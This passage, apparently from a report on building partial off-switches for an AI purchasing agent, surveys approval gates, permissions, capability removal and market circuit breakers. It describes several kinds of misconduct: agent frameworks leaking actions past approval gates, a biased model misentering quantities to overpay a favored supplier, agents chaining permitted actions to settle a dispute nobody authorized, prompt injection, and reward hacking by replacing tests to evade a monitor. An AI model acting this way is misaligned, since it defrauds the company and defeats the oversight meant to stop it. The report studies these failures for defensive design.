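The company can also keep the model working on everything and have a person approve its actions. *Agentao* (2026), software for running agents inside other applications, has a "plan" mode that allows planning and safe inspection but blocks changes to files, memory and tasks. In the purchasing system, the model would draft a settlement or recommend a supplier, and a gate would hold the request until a buyer decided whether to approve it.

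The gate has to sit outside the software that runs the agent. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used agent frameworks, which are ready-made toolkits for building the program around a model. Five of them offer approval before an action. In all five, if the agent requested two actions in the same step and only one needed approval, the other could go ahead while the whole run was supposed to be paused. Some frameworks also repeated actions after resuming, or completed them after reporting that the run had been canceled or had timed out.

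When Khan ran the unmodified frameworks with live models, actions leaked in 215 of 1,200 runs, including every run in which the model planned its actions in the vulnerable pattern. On a benchmark with more natural tasks, models made their changes one at a time, so the gap didn't appear. To close the gap, Khan added a separate gate that every action must pass through. The gate added about a millisecond per change and, provided nothing could bypass it, blocked all the violations that the tests had found.

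An approval gate takes effect with the next request, but the work then moves only as fast as people approve it. The gate also leaves in place most of the judgment the manager distrusts. A buyer who sees only the three bids the system recommends will probably pick one of them, and a busy buyer may approve whatever comes first. As Khan points out, a reliable gate can ensure that a rejection takes effect, but not that the person decides well.

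### Substituting a weaker or earlier model

The program can also send its requests to a different model. Control engineers use a related arrangement called the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complex one. For an AI system, the change happens in the orchestrator's settings or in a gateway between the program and its models, and it takes effect with the next request. All six functions can keep running, including the three the manager wanted to stop.

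Substitution is therefore a weak partial stop. It helps if a recent update introduced the fault, since the earlier model may not have it. It helps much less if the bias comes from the instructions, the purchasing records or the supplier's emails, because the replacement reads the same material. If the program also passes on the conversation so far, the replacement may continue from the previous model's arguments for the favored supplier.

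A weaker model isn't necessarily more predictable. In Pochampally's benchmark, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B was far more sensitive to the wording of a question than Claude Opus 4.8. The manufacturer would do better to use a small model only for reading invoices, where a program can check its answers against the orders.

### Routing requests by subject

A filter in front of the model can send requests on some subjects to a person or a weaker model, or answer them with a standard refusal, while all other requests continue as before. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, redirect certain scientific and security questions put to Claude Fable 5. If the filter is already running, a change to where a subject is sent takes effect at once, but adding a new subject requires examples and testing first.

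A request's subject is a poor guide to whether handling it requires judgment. "Pay this invoice" and "settle this invoice" concern the same supplier, the same goods and perhaps the same sum, but the second may require more judgment. A user can also reword a request to fit a permitted category. If the filter is itself a trained model, part of the judgment now happens in the filter. Routing works better for the manufacturer when it relies on a checkable fact, such as whether the invoice price is within 2% of the order price.

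### One model doing both kinds of work

Most of these designs assume that the program can identify which function a request belongs to, which can be difficult when one general model performs several functions. In a single reply, the model might read an invoice, decide that the supplier's complaint is fair and request the payment. The request that reaches the gateway looks like any other payment.

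A company can use one model for several functions and still keep those functions separate. The program can start a new exchange with the model for each function, provide only the documents that function needs, and accept only the kind of answer it should produce. Each function also gets its own credentials. The model could still choose a supplier while reading invoices, but the program wouldn't accept that choice as an answer, and the reading function can't place orders. However, information the model finds in an invoice won't be available in a later negotiation unless the program passes it on. A company whose agent does everything in one long conversation would have to rebuild the system before it could have this kind of partial switch.

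The program must also identify the function from facts it can check. Tallam discusses the confused deputy, an old security problem in which a program that has authority misuses it for a caller that doesn't. The payment function would become a confused deputy if it relied on the model's output to decide that an invoice matched, so the payment gateway should itself compare the invoice with the order. In small controlled tests, *AGENTCAP* rejected all nine attempts to escalate authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

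### Throwing the switch on the purchasing system

The manufacturer can combine several of these designs. Before anything goes wrong, it gives each function a separate permission and decides what will happen if the function loses it.

| Function | Permission | After the switch | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices | Read the invoice mailbox and fill in a fixed form | Kept | A clerk, for unreadable invoices |
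| Matching invoices to orders | Read approved orders | Kept | A clerk, for anything outside the tolerances |
| Paying matched invoices | Pay each invoice once, under $5,000, after the gateway confirms the match | Kept | A clerk, above the limit |
| Settling disputed invoices | Pay an agreed sum and email the supplier | Revoked | A clerk |
| Choosing suppliers | Create new orders | Revoked | A buyer, working from the approved list |
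| Negotiating terms | Email suppliers and edit draft contracts | Revoked | A buyer; existing terms stand until then |

The fallback for choosing suppliers needs some care, because a rule such as "reorder from the last supplier used" would take the decision away from the model but keep sending business to the supplier it favored.

When the manager throws the switch, the gateways at the payment service, the ordering system and the email server start rejecting requests under the three revoked permissions. The program then withdraws the matching credentials and switches the orchestrator to the fixed workflow. Disputes the system was handling go to the clerk. The gateways have to act first because otherwise the model could place one more order while the rest of the system was changing over.

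An ordinary invoice might list 12 office chairs at $91 each, against an order at $90. The model reads it and fills in the supplier number, order number, item code, quantity and unit price. The program finds the order, confirms that the codes and quantity agree, and compares the prices. It allows a 2% difference, so it accepts any price up to $91.80. The total of $1,092 is below the $5,000 limit, and no record shows an earlier payment. The gateway repeats the comparison and pays the supplier as quickly as before, using the account in the company's own supplier records and ignoring any account number on the invoice.

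Suppose the same supplier bills $110 per chair and says steel has become more expensive. The model fills in the form as before, but the price is 22% above the order price, so the program sends the invoice and the order to the clerk. The model adds no recommendation. If it requests payment anyway, the gateway blocks the request because the prices don't match. The clerk calls the supplier, agrees on $95 per chair and pays $1,140 under a separate login.

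The model can still help its favored supplier a little. If the supplier delivered and billed only 10 chairs, the model could enter 12 and cause an overpayment. The order limits the total to $1,101.60, the cost of 12 chairs at the highest accepted price, and a clerk who compares a sample of forms with the original invoices would find the error.

### Rebuilding a stopped judgment

People and other agents can sometimes rebuild a stopped function from tasks that are still running. Suppose the matching function accepts any two documents and answers "match" or "no match". A buyer who wants the system to choose among eight suppliers' bids could paste in two of them with a note asking for "match" if the first is better. By comparing each winner with the next bid, the buyer would have the system's choice after seven questions.

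Agents can do this without anyone intending it. A production-planning agent that is allowed to update orders might detect that the chairs are late and change the order price to $110. The disputed invoice would then match, and the payment function would pay it. Each step would be within someone's permissions, but together they would settle the dispute in the supplier's favor. Tallam warns about sequences like this, in which individually permitted actions change a business process in a way nobody authorized. Ordinary permission software tends to miss them because it checks each request separately.

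The buyer's trick is fairly easy to block by limiting inputs and outputs. The matching function can refuse pasted text and accept only an invoice from the mailbox and the number of an existing order. The reading function can return codes and numbers but no free-text "comments", where the model could include an opinion about the supplier.

The company needs limits on sequences of actions to block the planning agent. The program could match invoices only against the version of the order that a person approved before the invoice arrived. It could also forbid one task from both editing an order and paying against it. *AGENTCAP* supports bans of this kind and blocked both forbidden combinations in its tests. Tallam gives an example of a longer-lasting rule, under which an agent that has read confidential material can't send anything outside the company for the rest of the session.

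Several agents can also together exceed a limit that each of them respects. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes two purchasing agents working on a task that allows one purchase. Each has permission to buy one item, so together they can buy two. The remedy is a shared record in which the first agent reserves the purchase, so the second can't make another. The record also has to count requests whose outcome is unknown, since a purchase may have gone through even though no confirmation came back.

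Expiry times and budgets are poor substitutes for these rules. *AGENTCAP* tested a prompt injection scenario, in which text that an agent reads contains hostile instructions. The full scheme blocked all three malicious calls, but a version with only expiry times and a budget let through eight calls before the budget ran out. No limit inside the purchasing system can prevent a buyer from pasting the bids into an unrelated chatbot and following its advice. The company would need a staff rule to cover that.

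### What commercial switches do

Most commercial products described as kill switches for agents stop one agent completely. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, explains on a support page that an administrator must manually disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues the agent's permissions. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but according to Okta existing ones remain valid until they expire unless the administrator revokes them as well. A separate Okta announcement describes a feature called Universal Logout, which can "instantly revoke all access tokens" of an agent.

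CrowdStrike, a security company, introduced its AI Kill Switch in November 2026. Its product page (CrowdStrike, 2026) says that the switch terminates malicious agents in real time and prevents them from running again anywhere in the organization. In the summary of its launch post, the company promises less, offering quick control over access to AI models and a foundation for wider containment. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reported that at launch the switch cut an agent off from its models through a gateway, and that controls over devices, identities and cloud services were still to come. At the manufacturer, cutting off the model would stop invoice reading along with supplier choice.

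Other products offer finer control. CrowdStrike also sells approval gates that pause its own security agents when they call a sensitive tool. SC Media's *Orchid Security adds AI agent controls to identity platform* (2026) reports that Orchid's responses range from adjusting an agent's permissions to suspending workflows and revoking all its authority. *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions* (Anthony, 2026) describes an Okta gateway that decides in real time whether to authorize agents' actions. NVIDIA's OpenShell, available as an early preview, checks each action before it reaches the host computer and lets operators change an agent's permissions as its task develops.

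ServiceNow, which sells software for running business processes, argues for graduated responses. A kill switch is "not on and off", the company's Bhakti Pitre said in an interview reported in Anthony (2026), *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*. Pitre would only pause and investigate an agent that had stopped producing results, but would shut down one that was allowed to give 10% discounts and, after a prompt injection, was giving 100%. A limit in the program would have blocked the 100% discount without stopping the agent, but it wouldn't have determined which customers should get 10%. None of these makers describes a setting that sorts an agent's functions by how much judgment they use, so a customer who wanted a partial off-switch would have to draw up a table like the manufacturer's and translate it into permissions.

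## Removing a capability inside the model

All the switches described so far leave the model unchanged. After the manager revokes the purchasing permissions, the model can still rank suppliers, and a buyer or another agent may extract the ranking. Deleting the ability from the network would prevent this, but the model would still need to be able to read invoices. Researchers have deleted subjects such as biology from language models, and one team has deleted a habit of cheating on tests. Whether researchers could delete judgment depends on whether it occupies a separate part of the network.

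### Confining a subject so that it can be deleted

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, the model predicts the next word of a text, and the training software calculates how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. These changes make up the gradient. In ordinary training, any text can change any parameter, so knowledge of viruses ends up in parameters that are also used for other subjects.

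*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to confine what a model learns about a subject to chosen parameters by controlling the gradient. In one test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers directed the gradients from 20 virology-related words and word fragments, such as "RNA", to a small group of neurons, then deleted those neurons. Even after some retraining on virology, the model's prediction error was 0.182 higher on a set of biology texts and 0.032 higher on general web text.

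Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the idea into selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and aimed to remove its knowledge of biology. In every block of the network, they reserved for biology 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between words. Wikipedia's classifier identified the biology articles, which made up about 3.7% of the text.

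When the model read an article labeled as biology, it used all its parameters to make predictions, but the software set the gradient to zero everywhere except in the reserved parts, so only those parts learned from the article. For a random tenth of the remaining text, the software turned the reserved parts off so that the model learned to work without them. The model trained on the rest in the ordinary way. After training, Shilov and colleagues removed the biology knowledge by setting all the reserved parameters to zero.

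They compared the model with the deletion to two models trained on filtered data. One was trained without the biology articles, and the other without those on medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well. The model with the deletion was worse at predicting biology text than either of them, even though it had been trained on all the biology articles. Its general knowledge suffered about as much as if it had received 5 or 6% less training. On the three neighboring subjects, it did worse than the model trained without only biology and better than the one trained without all four subjects.

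The model relearned biology slowly when retrained. It needed 350 steps, with 92 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biology text, to match a model that had never had its biology knowledge removed. The strictly filtered model also needed 350 steps. All these results measure how well small models predict text, which is only a rough guide to what someone could do with the knowledge.

The method also works when some labels are missing, which would matter for a capability as hard to label as judgment. In an experiment with English and Spanish children's stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabeled. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Once the reserved parts had begun to specialize in Spanish, training on unlabeled Spanish text also changed mostly those parts.

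### Modules and adapters that detach

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, made the deletion more like a switch by giving the network a small extra module for each sensitive subject, next to a core that always runs. Leaving a module out removes most of the model's knowledge of its subject, and putting it back restores that knowledge. They trained a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. That single training run came close to matching five separate models, each trained on differently filtered data. The approach also worked in models with up to 5 billion parameters.

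A model keeps some ability on a subject after the module for that subject is turned off. With its module for stories about deadlines off, a small model trained on children's stories still predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model does 61% of the way through training. A model that had never seen such stories matched an ordinary model at 65%, because much of predicting a story depends on knowing general English. The performance gap between removed and retained subjects was wider in larger models.

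A detachable adapter is a small add-on that developers train after the main model, leaving the main model's parameters fixed. Roland and colleagues trained one adapter per subject on top of a model that had not been trained on any of the four subjects. The adapters worked about as well as the modules when used one at a time, but they generally got worse when several were on together. They also depended more than the modules on complete labels. When half the labels were missing, the main model learned much of the restricted material itself, and detaching the adapter couldn't remove it.

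The manufacturer could train an adapter for choosing suppliers and detach it during a partial stop. But a general-purpose model can compare bids without any adapter, so detaching it may not stop the model from choosing suppliers.

### Unlearning and circuit breakers

Most companies license a finished model, so they can't control how it was trained. Unlearning tries to remove a capability from a finished model by training it further on examples of that capability. One such method, MaxEnt, trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word in texts on the unwanted subject. Roland and colleagues found that retraining on about half a million tokens per subject mostly reversed the removal. In Shilov and colleagues' biology test, retraining took 50 steps to undo a leading unlearning method called RMU and 350 to undo selective gradient masking.

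Circuit breakers change a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text so far. Developers train the model on examples of harmful output until the representations that would lead to such output turn into something unrelated, and the model produces nonsense or stops partway. Including ordinary examples in the training keeps the other representations as they were.

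It is unclear whether a circuit breaker removes an ability or only blocks it, and developers still need examples of what to block. A circuit breaker for judgment would have to interrupt the model when it compares suppliers, but not when it decides whether a smudged digit is a 1 or a 7.

### From subjects to conduct

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, removed a behavior rather than knowledge of a subject. The behavior was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. Their models had to combine given numbers into a target number and return the test that checked the answer. A model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing a rule from it, or solving an easier problem. An automatic monitor caught only the replaced tests.

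When Ward and colleagues simply penalized the cheating that the monitor caught, the model learned to remove the rule instead, in about 26% of attempts. In their own method, the caught cheating changed only a removable add-on. The model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts during training, but after they deleted the add-on, cheating of every kind fell nearly to zero, and the share of problems it solved honestly was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. In a separate experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model didn't cheat on any of 99 programming tasks even when the prompt told it to, while the untrained model cheated on roughly 30%.

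This is the best evidence that developers can remove a behavior as well as knowledge of a subject. If the manufacturer could flag enough orders that wrongly favored one supplier, similar training might confine the favoritism to an add-on and delete it. But that would correct only one fault in the system's judgment and leave the rest of its judgment running. Ward and colleagues also report that the deleted add-on sometimes contains useful skills, and that the method fails when what the add-on learns from detected cheating doesn't extend to other forms of cheating.

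Judgment is much harder to label than a topic. An entire article can be about viruses, but weighing reasons may be part of almost everything a model does. To read a smudged price, for example, a model may weigh the shape of the mark against the price on the order. If training confined all such weighing to a removable part, removing that part could also remove the model's ability to read invoices. If training confined only supplier choice to that part, the model might still choose suppliers without it by using its general skill at comparing things.

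### Looking for judgment in the network

Some research finds that separate parts of a model handle different kinds of tasks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) gave six models 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they used pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers and estimated which neurons accounted for the difference. They then disrupted the most important 0.1% of neurons. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks of the same type, but by only 2.5% on tasks of the other types.

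These four types don't match the division between routine work and judgment. Choosing a supplier, for example, can involve arithmetic, knowledge of materials and a guess at whether a salesperson is bluffing. Han and colleagues included two tasks on judging social norms, which they counted as social reasoning, but every question in the study had one correct answer. The neurons they found may therefore help the model understand norms but not choose between them when they conflict.

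Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, found much less separation in Command A+, a model whose 218 billion parameters are divided among many small networks called experts. A router sends each piece of text to a few of them. Before any test, the researchers named six groups of 16 experts that seemed to specialize in mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese or Spanish. They counted a group as a module only if disabling it damaged its specialty more than disabling 16 random experts did, and damaged every other area at most a third as much as its specialty.

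Only the Arabic group passed under strict statistics. Disabling the mathematics group lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points in mathematics and 11 in general reasoning, but the tests had only 25 and 80 questions, respectively. When Salomone and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to the correct solutions, mathematics looked separate. One favorable measurement can therefore easily make an ability look separate. The study doesn't refute Han and colleagues, who chose single neurons by their effect on answers, whereas Salomone and colleagues chose whole experts by how often the router used them.

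In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of a model's weights that mattered least across a broad sample of text. The result was nearly the opposite of a judgment switch. The edited model kept 95 to 106% of its original scores in logical reasoning and 93 to 99% in finding facts in a supplied document, but only 66 to 74% in arithmetic. In one word problem, it set out every step correctly and then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. A purchasing system edited this way could still argue for one supplier over another but would be less reliable at calculating the total cost.

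Evaluation may be just as hard to remove on its own. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) identified "value neurons", whose activity predicts whether the model will reach a correct answer. When they zeroed 1% of the neurons in one layer, the model's score fell from 75.2% to 37.0% on a mathematics test and from 93.0% to 52.8% on school word problems, while recall of facts barely changed. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. If it holds up, removing this kind of evaluation would also damage bounded tasks that a partial off-switch is meant to preserve, such as word problems with answers that anyone can check.

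*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found planning in a specific place in only one of the models it tested. Ma and Rui had models complete rhyming couplets and copied in internal states from a run with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, changing five attention heads at the end of the first line redirected 57% of the rhymes, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole internal state there. Other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, also held information about the coming rhyme at that point, but replacing it had almost no effect.

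Other studies also suggest that planning varies with the model and the task. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the small model Gemma-2-2B improvises its rhymes, whereas earlier work found planning in Claude. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task. *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* (2025) identified a few experts that seem central to deliberation across several sciences. An operator could turn these experts off, but routine work might also suffer if they serve every subject.

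### What a convincing test would require

A better experiment would give a model the same three bids twice, once with a rule to take the lowest price and once with an instruction to choose the best value. Researchers would look for parts of the network that matter only in the second case and delete them. Because "best value" has no single right answer, they would have to change a price or delivery date and check whether the model's choice still responds sensibly. If the deletion worked, the choice would stop responding sensibly, even with new goods and wordings, but the model would still follow the lowest-price rule and read invoices correctly. Deleting the same number of random parts would have much less effect on the model's best-value choices.

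The capability would also have to stay lost after retraining and when users give the model hints. Shilov and colleagues expect that someone could get around their deletion by supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt. A buyer might likewise restore the model's ability to choose suppliers by explaining step by step how to compare bids.

Even successfully deleting a capability probably wouldn't stop the model from answering. When Han and colleagues disrupted the neurons for physical reasoning, the models still wrote grammatical text but reached wrong conclusions. A purchasing model without judgment might still name a supplier when asked, but for worse reasons. The company would still have to revoke the model's permission to place orders.

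### Building narrow models from the start

A company could instead avoid putting judgment and routine work in the same model. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz argues for systems that are very capable in one domain but too limited elsewhere to cause a catastrophe. The designer would specify how large the system's effects can be and how easily people can interrupt them, both inside and outside the domain. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is an existing example. A bounded assistant for drug research would understand chemistry but lack the skill to manipulate people or copy itself to other computers.

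The proposal is about catastrophic risk, but it would also give the manufacturer a simple partial off-switch. One narrow model would read invoices and another would handle suppliers, so the manager could turn off the supplier model and leave the invoice model running.

Bounded AI is related to Tool AI, Holden Karnofsky's 2012 proposal for systems that only recommend actions for people to take. Critics replied that users would want systems that act for them, that developers would exploit the vague definition, and that a capable enough system would have reasons to become more of an agent. Mateusz would let a bounded system act within its domain, and claims this reduces these problems without eliminating them. Mateusz leaves open whether any system can be both useful enough and safely limited. People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, which may point to a common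 core of intelligence. One commenter on the proposal thought it would be hard, with present knowledge, to get excellent reasoning in a narrow domain without also getting general reasoning.

Narrow training can also reduce performance. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks to tell whether 16 particular digits in a string of ones and zeros contained an odd number of ones. Of the 40 networks whose training also included easier versions with four digits each, 27 learned the 16-digit task, while none of the 40 trained on that task alone did. Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived, and note that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad range of text.

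Trimming a general model and retraining it may take less data than training a small one from scratch, as Michaud and colleagues found for predicting Python code. But after retraining, trimming random parts worked about as well as trimming the parts that seemed least important for Python, so the skill didn't appear to be confined to parts they could identify. They suggest that narrow models could match general ones if general ability is a large collection of separate skills, but may always be weaker if it comes from a single algorithm.

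*EMO* (2026) trains a general model whose parts can also work alone. For each training document, the router picks a pool of experts and uses only that pool for every word in the document. Groups of experts can then specialize without anyone labeling the data. But a supplier's letter can contain both an invoice number and an argument for a higher price, so specialization by document wouldn't separate reading from judgment.

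Reading invoices is probably the easiest of the manufacturer's functions to give to a narrow model, because past invoices and the amounts clerks recorded from them provide labeled examples. The narrow model would probably fail more often on unfamiliar layouts and languages, so more invoices would go to the clerk every day, even if the manager never used the switch.

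## Circuit breakers: what trips a partial stop and what resets it

The manufacturer's switch works only after the purchasing manager notices a problem and throws it. A circuit breaker trips automatically, stopping part of a system when a measurement crosses a preset limit, and a reset procedure determines when that part may run again. The breakers used in electrical networks, software and stock markets are analogies for a partial stop of AI, though the rules for trading firms come close because they cover programs that decide what to buy.

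### Electrical networks

Electricity usually passes through several breakers on its way to a machine. In a factory, for example, a 400-amp main breaker might feed a 100-amp breaker for the workshop, which feeds a 20-amp breaker for one drill. If the drill's cable shorts, the same surge flows through all three. Opening the main breaker would stop the surge but cut power to the whole factory. Engineers therefore choose and set the breakers so that the one nearest the fault trips first, a practice called selective coordination.

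Larger breakers have higher limits and longer delays so that the breaker closest to a fault opens first. If a drill short-circuits, its breaker might open after 0.02 seconds, the workshop's after 0.2 and the main breaker after 0.4. Once the drill's breaker opens, the current through the other two returns to normal before their delays run out. If the drill's breaker jams, the workshop's breaker opens instead and cuts off a larger area.

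With these delays, a short circuit right beside the main breaker burns for the full 0.4 seconds, because no smaller breaker lies in its path. Some installations solve this with a signal wire. A breaker that detects a fault signals the one above it to wait, and trips at once if no breaker below has signaled it.

The manufacturer could arrange its stops in the same way. A run of bad settlements would trip the first stop, which would revoke the permission to settle disputes. If unexplained payments continued, a second trip would revoke all three high-discretion permissions, and a third would stop the whole system. The wider stops would matter most if the first had cut off the wrong function.

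### Software

Software breakers protect programs that depend on other programs. Suppose the purchasing program sends the bank two payment requests a second, and the bank's service stops responding. Each request times out after 10 seconds, so 20 requests are soon waiting at once. If the program also retries them, it adds to the load on the failing service.

A software circuit breaker between the two programs has three states. While it is closed, requests pass through and the breaker records whether they succeed. If 10 of the last 20 requests fail, it opens and rejects every request immediately for 30 seconds. It then becomes half-open and lets five trial requests through. If all five succeed, the breaker closes; otherwise it opens for another 30 seconds.

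With these settings, the tenth failure comes at about 12:00:15, and the breaker opens. At 12:00:45, it lets the trial requests through. The first of them fails at 12:00:55, so the breaker opens again until 12:01:25. If the bank's service recovers at 12:01:00, the next trials succeed and payments resume by about 12:01:28. The company misses almost half a minute of working service but avoids flooding the bank with requests.

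This circuit breaker design needs evidence of failure within seconds. A failed payment produces a timeout or an error code, but a biased choice of supplier still produces a valid order. The same problem affects the half-open state, in which the breaker lets a few trial orders through before it closes or opens again. Five trial orders provide almost no evidence in that time about the quality of the choices.

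### Market halts

U.S. stock exchanges use falling prices as the trigger. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an official guide for investors, all trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onward. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

The exchanges set a separate price band for each stock, based on its average price over the previous five minutes, and nobody can trade outside it. If the price reaches the edge of the band and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. A mistaken order in one company's shares therefore doesn't have to interrupt trading in any others.

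The exchanges took several attempts to find suitable limits for the whole market. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges and industry advisers, gives the history.

| Adopted | Falls that halt trading | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, then 12% and 19% | Neither limit ever tripped |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points, about 5.4% and 8.5% when the exchanges proposed them | Both tripped on October 27, 1997, the first at a fall of 4.54% |
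| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | None tripped in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the index fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 | The first limit tripped four times in March 2020 |

The 1997 limits went out of date within months because the index rose while the limits stayed fixed in points. By October, a 350-point drop was a percentage fall that had already occurred on 11 days since 1945. A purchasing system that tripped after ten complaints a week would have the same flaw if the company doubled its orders.

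In March 2020, the halts promptly reached all 9,000-plus stock symbols. But CME, the exchange that trades S&P 500 futures, learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading manually about a minute later. Around 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. The manufacturer would have a similar gap if its ordering system stopped automatically but somebody had to phone the email server's administrator.

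### Kill functions at trading firms

European law requires trading firms to have something close to a partial off-switch. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel only the bad ones. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that firms don't need a single button, but a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset.

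RTS 6 distinguishes algorithms that decide what to buy or sell from those that carry out a decision already made, which resembles the division between judgment and routine work. But a firm can use the kill function to cancel one algorithm's orders whether or not that algorithm exercises discretion.

The regulation also requires a trading system to shut off automatically after it has executed the same strategy a preset number of times, and to stay off until a designated staff member turns it back on. Monitoring systems must produce alerts within five seconds of an event, and firms must be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading.

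In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, and orders above preset credit or capital limits, before they reach the market.

### Knight Capital

The broker Knight Capital lacked adequate controls of this kind on August 1, 2012. As the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) recounts, Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. A technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a long-discontinued function called Power Peg. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, so incoming orders with that flag started Power Peg on the eighth server.

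Power Peg kept sending orders after the customers' original orders had been filled. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares without retesting Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Knight had no adequate control on the router's output, such as a comparison between the orders entering the router and those leaving it. It also had no procedure to halt the router when the router itself behaved abnormally. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Senior staff watched the positions grow on a monitoring screen that showed no limits and gave no automatic alerts. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power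 Peg error, but nobody acted on them.

Staff made the losses worse when they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Shutting down only the eighth server would have been enough, but nobody knew the fault was there. Until they found it, disconnecting the router from the market was the safer choice, but Knight had no clear guidance on when to do that. A company that responds to strange behavior by restoring an earlier AI model runs a similar risk if the old model's settings no longer suit the company's current tools.

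Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) addresses this kind of loop by telling firms to check each small order and also to check the running total of small orders against the original order. The purchasing system needs a similar running total for its small settlements.

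### The magnet effect

People who know where a breaker will trip may change their behavior as the limit approaches. Traders who fear being unable to sell during a halt might rush to sell before it, and their selling could cause the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

From January 1, 2016, China's market-wide circuit breaker halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. On January 4, the first trading day, the index fell 5% at 1:12 p.m. and hit the second limit at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On January 7, the halts came at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., the second about a minute after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the breaker the next day.

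*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, examines index futures over those four trading days. As the index neared a limit, sudden price jumps became more likely and demand to trade increased. Ordinary volatility and the chance of a further price fall stayed about the same. During a large market move in a period without breakers, the distance to the same level had no significant effect on jumps. This makes general panic a less convincing explanation, although four days is a very short record.

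U.S. markets also show evidence of a magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a halt that traps investors in stocks they may want to sell. Investors demand a lower price to take that risk, so the price falls faster near the limit. According to Vereckey's account of the research, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, U.S. futures data from 2013 to 2020 broadly fit the model, with volatility and trading both rising as the limit approached. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that, by one measure, the pull of individual stocks' price ceilings rose sixfold when the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt, but it relied on a small group of stocks.

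Other studies found the opposite. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that trading calmed as single stocks approached their daily limits. That doesn't settle the question for halts, because a price limit still lets people trade at prices inside it. *Circuit breakers and market quality* examined the four U.S. halts of March 2020 and found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before them.

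The MWCB Working Group also found no magnet effect in March 2020. On March 11, the index fell 6.07% and rebounded before reaching the 7% threshold. On March 16, it fell as far as 12.18% without reaching the 13% threshold. These cases count against a strong magnet effect, but the evidence is weak. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the market's opening, which left little time for anyone to react to an approaching limit. The group also included the exchanges that run the halts.

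Researchers also disagree about the benefits of those halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and trading costs rose immediately after reopening, but that the halts encouraged investors to buy the stocks that had fallen hardest. Hui Chen told Vereckey that the market had shown no obvious signs of dysfunction and would probably have been fine without the halts. Sifat and Mohamad (2020) describe the research as mixed in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* and note that market-wide halts are too rare to study easily.

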